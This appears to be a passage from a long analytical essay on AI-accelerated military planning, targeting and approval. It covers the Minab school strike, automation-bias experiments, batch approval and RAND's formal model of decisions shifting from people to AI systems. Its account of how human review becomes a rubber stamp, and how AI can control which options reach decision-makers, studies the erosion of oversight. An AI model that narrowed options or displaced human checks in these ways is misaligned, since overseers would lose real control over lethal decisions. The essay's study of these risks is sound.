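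The company with the best tool had prepared the same briefing for its software by adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a usable form. The published time of under a minute excludes this preparation and covers only generating the plan. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat at least part of the preparation whenever the data changed. The organisers also added the effects of weather by hand, so DASH-3 was a weak test of the kind of mistake Claude had described.

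Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a unit can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long, drafting courses of action instantly would shorten the planning by less than 8 per cent.

MASH was an attempt to speed up more of those steps at once. Captain Adam Sochia, a crew member, said that a tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. This is the impression of one participant, who had also had a week's practice by then. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that early trends matched the previous results but that analysis was continuing. Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, has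 no times or error rates. In it, Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those will be harder to score, because judges can disagree about which plans are viable.

### Old data, planted data and a shared picture

Faster analysis makes some information fresher. Suppose images take six hours to arrive and analysts need ten hours to study them. The images are then 16 hours old when someone makes a choice, and instant analysis would cut that to six. But faster analysis does not correct a record that was already out of date, such as a database entry that still lists a building's use from five years ago. It may even make the error easier to miss, since an analyst who spends a day on a file has more chances to notice that the entry is old.

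White warns that opponents can also feed false signals into sensors to provoke a predictable response. Combining sources gives some protection, because the opponent then has to deceive several sensors at once. The protection is weaker if the software merges conflicting reports into a single high-confidence label without showing the analyst the conflict.

Detection can also fail without anyone interfering. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and asked the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is a good safeguard, but it depends on people checking enough raw images to notice the decline, and detection software is meant to spare them most of that checking.

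More and more people now rely on the same picture. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), and the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands in October 2026. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

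Those separate systems wasted a lot of time, but they sometimes provided an independent check. Suppose two teams with different sources each fail to notice a mislabelled building one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it one time in a hundred. If both teams rely on the same map label, and anything that misleads one also misleads the other, both miss it one time in ten. A second opinion then takes as long as before but adds almost nothing. Manson gives a related warning that Maven's process has become so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

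### Which options reach a person

AI can widen the range of options that people consider. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, said that a request to investigate something would normally bring to mind a particular reconnaissance plane. The exercise prompted Mucheberger to think of satellites, which could do the job without endangering a crew. This helps planners who know their own service far better than the others.

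The same tools can also discard options before anyone sees them. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how the three programs in MASH worked in sequence. The first recommended possible actions against a target. For each action, the second ranked the aircraft, weapons or other capabilities best suited to it. The third added any support that each pairing of action and capability needed, such as refuelling or jamming. If the first program left out the option to keep watching the target, the later ones could not restore it.

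Small omissions add up in a chain like this. Suppose each program keeps the best option on its list 95 per cent of the time. After three programs, that option is still on the list in about 86 per cent of cases, so in about one case in seven the crew chooses without seeing it. A crew under time pressure would find this hard to detect, because the list would still be long and every item on it might be workable.

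Ohlund said the aim is to give the commander the "highest quality menu of decisions", which makes the ranking rule very important. A rule that ranks options higher for a short time to strike will tend to push slower and more reversible actions down the list. During DASH-2 the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which helps a crew judge the options it can see. To find out what the software had left out, the crew would also need to see some rejected options or write down a few of its own before looking at the list.

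### Recognition and understanding

White describes how observing and orienting merge into "recognition", drawing on equipment that forces already use. The F-35 fighter combines its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor. An army system similarly overlays maps, drone feeds and heat signatures on an infantry soldier's view. White compares this with the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that experienced leaders usually recognise a familiar pattern and act on the response that goes with it, rather than weighing up a list of options. In White's view, the new equipment automates that recognition.

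White's second stage, anticipation, adds forecasts. Some systems combine past enemy movements, supply routes and terrain to predict days in advance where an opponent will set up defensive positions. A correct forecast helps by giving commanders more time, which staff can use for checking, rather than by making them work faster. However, the models learn from past data, so they can fail to predict an opponent who does something new.

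The reader who objected that White's "recognition" is only better observation also thought White had taken too little from Klein. In that reader's summary, experts do four things. They read cues and form expectations, notice when something is missing, mentally run through a plan to see where it fails, and build a story about what is causing events. Sorting images into categories covers part of the first. People need the other three most when an opponent is deceiving them or the situation is new.

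In DASH-2, the software recognised the target and found an infrared weapon that normally suits it. A planner who imagined the strike from launch to impact would have noticed that the cloud was a problem for that weapon. The software missed this step of Klein's process, which has little to do with recognition, and faster or sharper sensors would not have supplied it.

The reader's comment also points out that a model's confidence score reflects choices made long before the operation, including its training data, labels and assumptions about how the enemy behaves. In Boyd's terms, the model comes with an orientation built in. The analysts using it may never have discussed those assumptions, just as the water company's engineer never questioned the map.

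Software might help with some of the missing steps. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a project at the US Military Academy to build simulation into the army's command software, so that commanders could test courses of action during an operation. Early experiments showed practical constraints as well as benefits. A simulation would have caught the problem with the infrared weapon only if it included clouds, so people would still need to ask what the model leaves out.

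The reader recommends short pauses in which staff ask whether a label is a fact or a probability, and which single piece of evidence would most change their assessment. White proposes audits at random moments, in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-made plan. A one-hour audit would add a tenth to the time of a ten-hour analysis, but would take sixty times as long as a one-minute analysis. At that speed, staff can audit only a small sample of the plans.

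## Approving: what happens to human review when the rest speeds up

Approval is usually a person's last chance to stop an action before it happens. An approver checks whether the facts are right, the law or the organisation's rules allow the action, and it would serve its purpose. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British targeting doctrine gives the last two questions to different people. A legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or lead local people to stop supplying intelligence to the attacker. Such policy questions are hard to hand to software because no fixed rule settles them.

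The person who approves a decision is also responsible for the result, and must be free to refuse. If superiors overrule every refusal, the officer is only recording decisions that other people have made.

### Four ways to shorten approval

| Method | Example | What the organisation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reviewers | The lawyer reads the file but the policy adviser doesn't | Any question that only the missing reviewer would have raised |
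| Less time per case | The officer reads a one-page summary | A comparison of the summary with the original evidence |
| Batch approval | The officer signs a list of fifty cases | A cheap way to refuse one of them |
| Pre-authorisation | Software acts whenever set conditions are met | A person's knowledge of the particular case |

Suppose 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong and an officer signs them in lists of fifty. About 64 per cent of the lists will contain at least one mistake. If the officer can only accept or reject a whole list, keeping out every mistake means rejecting all of those lists, along with the good recommendations in them. Most officers would probably sign a list that looked right on the whole.

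Pre-authorisation is approval given early, as with the automated air defences that Summers describes. Its advantage is that the approver can take weeks to set the limits within which the machine may act, while an officer at a screen has seconds to decide. But the approver has to express the permission as conditions that sensors can measure, such as speed and heading, which makes it hard to account for an ally's likely reaction. The permission can also remain in force after the circumstances that justified it have changed, if nobody remembers to withdraw it.

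### Twenty seconds and 1.2 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli military system. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them that the army used it to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. That check might catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss any man marked by mistake.

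The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from officers' memories, not logs, so it is evidence that some of them followed this practice but a weak basis for estimating an average.

In March 2023 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. Software picked out claims in which the diagnosis did not match the test or treatment, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty refusals took about ten seconds. Patients later sued the company.

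Cigna replied that nobody went without care, because patients had already been treated, and that the software was a simple code-matching tool, not AI. If so, the case is evidence about batch approval more than about AI. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, while the doctors would have needed 25,000 hours to spend five minutes on each.

A short review can be adequate. Someone confirming a single obvious fact may need only a second. But a review is too short when the decision depends on evidence that nobody could have read in that time.

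### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it among 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten more rounds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft.

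In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could switch their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether it was right. They also varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants switched 23 per cent of the time when they had the choice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with moderate familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. People who got every practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

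Some of the advice was correct, however, so switching doesn't by itself show automation bias. Participants also gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an approver often sees the recommendation first. The harder rounds gave participants both less time and a worse view of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

A smaller experiment did vary time pressure separately. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate beside them. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

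| Result | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| AI-aided estimates in which bad advice overturned a correct judgement | 7% | 7% |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI estimate (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

For the third row, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. The countdown didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but there were only 19 such cases in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Under the countdown, the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI overall.

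The software still improved the average estimate. But of the judgements that its advice moved across the threshold, 38 went from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Experts also felt more confident with the AI's help, and those who felt more confident tended to rely on it more. A supervisor therefore shouldn't take a reviewer's confidence as a sign that the reviewer has checked.

Effort matters as well as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An approval screen that requires one click to accept but a written explanation to refuse would create the same incentive.

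AI advice can also discourage people from saying "I don't know", which is how an approver sends a file back for more work. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which this happened even when the advice was wrong. Putting money at stake made participants override the AI more often and improved their accuracy, but they were still less willing to suspend judgement than without AI advice.

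Professionals may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. This is reassuring about specialists who have time and a reason to care, but less so about those whose managers track how many cases they handle per hour.

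### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the two sites by 2017, and that a year later the school had a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

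Most of what is public about the decision comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The targeting record still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One American analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that didn't connect to the main military intelligence database. The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

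The officials did cite over-reliance on AI, in that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, these staff were relying on a check that nobody was making. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

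*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) quotes former military officials who blamed humans rather than AI, because humans had curated the outdated data. Their view is compatible with the investigators' account, since people can create an error and then miss it because they trust software to catch it.

Other parts of the review had shrunk too. With Maven, staff did much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault also left less time to finalise targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one, and it did not review the school site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Nobody knows whether one would have exposed the mistake, although the team's work included mapping the civilian surroundings of targets.

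Much about AI's role is still unknown. The head of Central Command confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), but his statement was about the campaign, not this target. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. In October, officials intended to withhold the investigation's report until after the elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There is no public evidence that AI misread an image of the school or produced its false label. It is also not public whether software or staff moved the site up the list, or how long anyone spent on the file before approving it.

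The strike was part of the background to a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Authenticating a target means confirming that it matches its description in the file. An approver can't do that by rereading an out-of-date file, however carefully. The day after the hearing, UN investigators said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

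After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Evidently, software can do some of the checking that staff had wrongly assumed it was already doing, and can do it without adding much time.

### RAND's model of who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, offer a way to measure the shift of decisions from people to machines. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. A coalition is "decisive" if its members can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants, and "minimal" if removing any one member would end that power. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed,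 how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems.

When three officers approve strikes by majority vote, any two of them can decide, so there are three possible deciding pairs, all human. If an AI system takes over one seat, only one of those pairs is still entirely human. If AI systems hold two seats, they can outvote the remaining officer, who needs the vote of at least one of them to decide anything.

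Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people lose power. Organisations can remove people from decisions or give AI systems a say, and replacing an officer on the panel with an AI system does both. AI can also control the agenda without a vote, by shaping which options reach the people who have one. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that definition, so who is in the coalition matters as much as its size.

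Voting power alone doesn't show whether a reviewer has become a rubber stamp. If every strike needs both the software's recommendation and an officer's signature, the officer belongs to every minimal coalition that can approve one, even after signing ten thousand recommendations without refusing any. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests also watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system's authority covers. These trends would help, but a falling override rate could mean that reviewers have stopped looking or that the software now makes fewer mistakes.

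### The case for shorter approval

Delay can also kill. If a missile will hit a ship in 40 seconds and an officer needs a minute to approve an interception, the review has the same result as a refusal. Human approval can then save the crew only if it is given in advance.

Even when there is time for a review, it may add nothing. The Cipher Brief's opinion article on machine-speed warfare argues that a reviewer who redoes the AI's work cancels much of the benefit of using it, while one who doesn't has little reason to be there. It accepts that reviewers in some settings catch real errors, including obvious ones that AI is bad at recognising, but argues that such errors are becoming rarer. The argument is hard to answer where checking takes as long as the original work, but checking can be much quicker. An analyst may need weeks to find a suspicious building and only a minute to see that it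 has a playground.

The pathology experiment supports the same view. The experts' average error was 12.2 points with AI and a ten-second countdown, compared with 13.6 points without AI and with no time limit. Banning the software to protect independent judgement would probably have made a laboratory's estimates slower and less accurate.

A reviewer who can't keep up may be worse than no reviewer. Engineers may accept a higher error rate because they count on the reviewer to catch mistakes, and commanders may approve bolder uses for the same reason. When something goes wrong, the organisation can blame the reviewer, who never had a realistic chance of stopping it.

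An invented example shows when review is worthwhile. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A hurried reviewer catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which prevents 20 bad actions, but also refuses 3 per cent of the 950 good ones, which blocks about 28 good actions. If taking a bad action and blocking a good one are equally harmful, the review does more harm than good, even without counting the delay. It is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

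If the software improves until only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer prevents 4 bad actions and blocks about 30 good ones, so the ratio has to be more than 7. Better software therefore weakens the case for reviewing everything. The ratio for blocking a suspicious email is probably well below 7, since the recipient can retrieve it later. The ratio for bombing a building that may be a school is far higher, and the sensible response to a weak review there is to improve the review.

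### Thresholds, audits and minimum times

One proposed remedy is to sort decisions by stakes in advance, pre-authorise those that are easy to reverse and keep full review for the rest. Before allied governments fully integrate AI into targeting, Summers wants them to agree which judgements to leave to humans. Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields, based partly on whether a decision can be reversed.

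This works only if each case ends up in the right class. A rule requiring extra review for schools would not have helped in Minab, where the record described a military site. A rule based on the age of the evidence might have helped, since recent satellite images would have shown the walls and the pitch. Misclassification can also defeat pre-authorisation, because even careful conditions for firing at enemy missiles do not protect a friendly aircraft that the system labels as one. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's tracking failed, as did its ability to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. A habit of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the accidents, which killed three people.

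Random audits like those White proposes can also measure how often fast approvals are wrong, ideally with auditors who judge each case before seeing the AI's recommendation. Detecting rare errors requires large samples. If 1 per cent of approvals are wrong, an audit of 100 cases has a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors. Auditors would need to examine about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For irreversible actions, the audit must also happen before execution to help the people whose cases are sampled.

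An audit can become a reason to stop reviewing. Officers told +972 that the Israeli army authorised broad use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and put the accuracy at about 90 per cent. The sample provided an estimate of the error rate, but someone still had to decide whether one wrong name in ten was acceptable.

Organisations can also test reviewers by planting errors in the work they review. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If the override rate falls but reviewers still catch nearly all the planted errors, the software has probably improved.

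Another remedy is a minimum review time. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites studies in which people who had enough time after receiving AI advice evaluated it better and followed it blindly less often. People who had little time to look at a case before the advice arrived relied on it more. Reviewers should therefore get part of the minimum time before they see the recommendation. Boudreaux similarly sets out ideas before asking a model anything, for fear of accepting whatever it offers.

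More time doesn't guarantee a better check, though. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares AI predictions alone with predictions that came with written explanations. People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, and much of the increase came in cases where it was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower but hardly changed their accuracy. Reviewers need something to check the recommendation against, such as a recent image or a colleague who knows the site. Otherwise they may spend the extra time just reading the software's case for its recommendation.

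A minimum review time also limits how many actions an organisation can take. At half an hour each, 1,000 cases need 500 hours of review, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person can finish them in under six hours. To review the same number of cases in a day, an organisation that requires half an hour per case has to hire about 62 more reviewers. Otherwise it has to approve fewer actions.

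## Executing and adapting: acting sooner than results can be known

When a person approves every action, the speed of approval limits how many actions an organisation can take before it learns anything. Pre-authorisation removes this limit, because a machine that already has permission can act within a fraction of a second and act again while people are still finding out what its first action did.

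### How a prediction sets off an action

A gun defending a ship has to aim at a point the incoming missile hasn't reached yet. Suppose the missile approaches at 300 metres a second, the gun's shells travel at 1,000 metres a second, and the missile is 1,500 metres away when the gun fires. The shell meets the missile about 1.2 seconds later, after the missile has come some 350 metres closer. The software recalculates the meeting point with each new radar reading. It fires the gun when a hit is likely and the target's speed, height and heading match the conditions the crew set beforehand. A missile at this speed covers its last five kilometres in 17 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to check anything.

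White uses the term "predict-act" for systems that act when a confidence score exceeds a preset threshold. White's defensive examples are the Aegis system on American warships, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. Attack weapons now use the same method. Small drones in Ukraine can steer themselves through the last part of their flight when jamming cuts them off from the pilot.

White also sees a change in how speed is supposed to help a side win. Boyd wanted to present opponents with problems faster than they could deal with them. Under predict-act, a force tries to forecast an opponent's move and act before it happens. This makes learning harder, because if no attack comes after a pre-emptive strike, the side that struck can't tell whether it prevented an attack or the opponent never planned one.

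White advises commanders to demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and to accept a lower score in fast defensive fighting. A simple comparison of costs supports this. Let p be the probability that an approaching object is hostile, M the harm from failing to fire at a real attacker, and F the harm from firing at something harmless. Firing does less harm on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

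p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack is nine times as harmful as a mistaken shot, the machine should fire whenever the probability of an attack is above 10 per cent. If a mistaken shot is nine times as harmful as a missed attack, perhaps because it could start a war, the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

The formula works only if the score is an accurate probability. Suppose that of 100 past objects that scored 90 per cent, only 60 were hostile. A commander who set the threshold at 90 per cent would be accepting far more mistaken shots than intended. The only way to discover this is to compare old scores with what the objects turned out to be, so even a fully automatic response depends on somebody studying its results. White would also add teams that try to fool their own side's systems, and default responses that are defensive or do nothing, so that uncertainty leads to restraint.

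Leaving the decision to fire to people doesn't guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. As O'Connor recalls, there was little or no AI at the time, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Faulty trading software can keep trading for as long as its owner's credit lasts. On 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital made 45 minutes of unwanted trades that cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial regulator, describes the failure. The software was ordinary automation, not AI, but the case shows what happens when a machine acts faster than its owners can diagnose a fault.

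Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

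In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up without its counter and kept trading long after the orders were complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute of trading.

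Knight's staff had some warning before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades the system couldn't match to an order. But several kinds of trade ended up in that account, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The firm's monitoring tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

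The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse.

The staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, and they could have stopped the losses without knowing the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but had not connected the limit to the router. The unwanted positions grew fast enough, on average, to pass $2 million in less than a second. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose later would have been slower, but disconnecting the router after ten minutes would still have prevented 35 minutes of trading. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and that having a second person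 check the installation could have prevented the event.

### Whether it hit and whether it helped

Knight could have counted its wrong trades as they happened. Many actions are harder to judge. An air force can learn from a photograph whether a bomb hit a bridge, but it may need months to learn whether the loss of the bridge brought the war closer to an end.

AI can greatly speed up the quick kind of feedback, because that feedback consists mostly of collecting and comparing data. It can also speed up warnings. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the air force officer Patricia Brennan reports that the head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew can use such a warning to change course, and the next update can show whether the new course is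 safer.

Some results take longer to learn because they depend on what other people decide and on events that haven't happened yet. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, strikes killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A former Israeli intelligence agent quoted by Jones and Kinsella said the killing took sixty seconds. Nobody could learn that quickly how his death would change Iranian policy, because that depended on who took over and what they chose to do. His son took over, and Iran was still fighting nine months later.

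Software can look for early signs of a change in policy, such as shipping movements or intercepted messages, and forecast the results that aren't yet known. These forecasts are useful for planning but can't replace the actual results, since they may rest on the same mistaken beliefs that led to the action.

An organisation may also neglect slow feedback because quick feedback is so encouraging. *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the psychologist Brandt Smith, describes a military unit whose first strikes go well. Its members grow more confident and ask fewer questions. Later, hitting important targets stops producing results. The analysts adjust thresholds and collect more data but don't ask whether the pattern they are tracking still exists. In Smith's view, faster cycles make this worse because the unit takes more actions based on an outdated picture before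 anyone questions it.

Smith illustrates the idea with a small simulation in which software agents learn a successful strategy and stick to it for some time after conditions have changed. The simulation uses no data from real units, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is. As a remedy, Smith proposes a review when things are going well, in which staff would write down their current explanation, at least one rival explanation, and the conditions under which each would fail.

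Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged. An AI tool that copies existing practice can repeat such errors faster.

### Correcting on old information

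Late feedback can do more than postpone a correction. If people respond strongly enough to information that is out of date, their corrections can make the error grow. A standard equation for delayed correction shows how:

dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)

Here x is the size of the error and dx/dt is how fast it is changing. The delay τ is how old the information is, and k is how strongly people respond to it. The minus sign means they always act to reduce the error they can see. The error settles to zero only if k × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57.

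At the limit, the error swings back and forth forever without growing or shrinking. Suppose x follows the wave cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), and the correction is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two are equal when ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, which gives k × τ = π/2. The swings die away if the response is weaker or the delay is shorter, and they grow if the response is stronger or the delay is longer.

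In an invented example, a warehouse has been holding 100 pallets too many, and its stock reports are two days old (τ = 2). If k is 0.5 a day, the manager removes half the reported surplus each day, which is 50 pallets at first. After two days the surplus is gone, but the latest report still describes the stock before the removals began, so the manager keeps removing pallets and the warehouse runs short.

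| | k = 0.5 a day | k = 1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| k × τ | 1 | 2 |
| Error at the start | 100 too many | 100 too many |
| Peak of the first swing | 50 too few, on day 4 | 150 too few, on day 3 |
| Peak of the second swing | 24 too many, around day 9 | 208 too many, around day 7 |
| Peak of the third swing | 11 too few, around day 13 | 287 too few, around day 11 |

The manager who responds more strongly clears the surplus in one day instead of two and looks more decisive, but by the second week that manager's error is nearly three times the original.

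Faster reports would solve the problem. If they were one day old, k = 1 would make k × τ equal 1, and the stock would go through the same swings as in the middle column in half the time. A stronger response also helps when the current one is too weak. With a two-day delay, the error dies away fastest when k is about 0.18 a day, so a manager who corrects less than that should correct more. A higher k makes the stock overshoot.

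Some errors, like fires, grow while people wait. If an error grows at a rate a, the correction strength k must exceed a just to keep up. If the delay is longer than 1/a, no value of k will control the error, and the only remedies are faster information or slower growth.

AI that speeds up planning and execution lets an organisation respond more strongly each day, which raises k. If the slow feedback arrives no sooner, k × τ rises too. This is only an analogy, since nobody can measure k for a military campaign, and progress in a war isn't a single number. People can also act in ways the equation doesn't include. The warehouse manager could keep a list of the pallets already removed and subtract them from the old report, which would prevent most of the overshooting. A commander can stop and wait for results. The equation also leaves out opponents, who may change their behaviour in response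 to a correction.

### The air campaign against Iran

The Washington Institute reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. O'Connor reports that they reached 13,000 by the one-month mark. The daily average was therefore between about 340 and 430, less than half the first day's total. The first day's total was probably so high because planners had prepared the target list before the war began.

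In August the defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, put the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, which allows just under three minutes for each. This is an average rate, so some targets may have had hours of attention and others a few seconds. Arquilla blames the air force's obsession with a high tempo for mistakes such as the strike on the school in Minab.

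Feedback on whether the bombing was achieving its purpose came much more slowly. If it takes a month to see whether an air campaign is changing a government's policy, US forces would have struck more than 10,000 targets before they could tell, even at the lower daily average.

Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that the campaign had met its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. In June, *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) concluded that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. Cooper and Turse judge success by different standards, since Cooper can count damage to missile sites and ships as success even if the Iranian government makes no concessions.

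The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war. According to O'Connor, Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". The US military had become so quick at striking targets that it had nearly run out of them before the war was over. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by 23 November talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start.

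On 4 December, nine months after the first strikes, Iran's top security official said that the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf for much of the world's oil, would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* also reports that a British naval monitoring centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November. The US military was blockading Iran's ports and had redirected at least 163 vessels. President Trump argued that the blockade was enough and that the United States no longer needed a deal. But he and Vice President Vance had acknowledged, according to O'Connor, that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterms.

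### Wrong aims, air power or too little time

One explanation for this outcome is that the campaign had the wrong aims. Military Strategy Magazine argues that air power may well be enough to destroy nuclear sites and missile forces and set a country back for some years, but that leaders go wrong when they mistake this for political transformation. Steven Feldstein made a similar complaint to O'Connor, that leaders had conflated speed and scale with victory. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* took a similar view early in the war and expressed doubt that language models could help much with strategy. If this explanation is right, a slower campaign with the same aims would also have failed.

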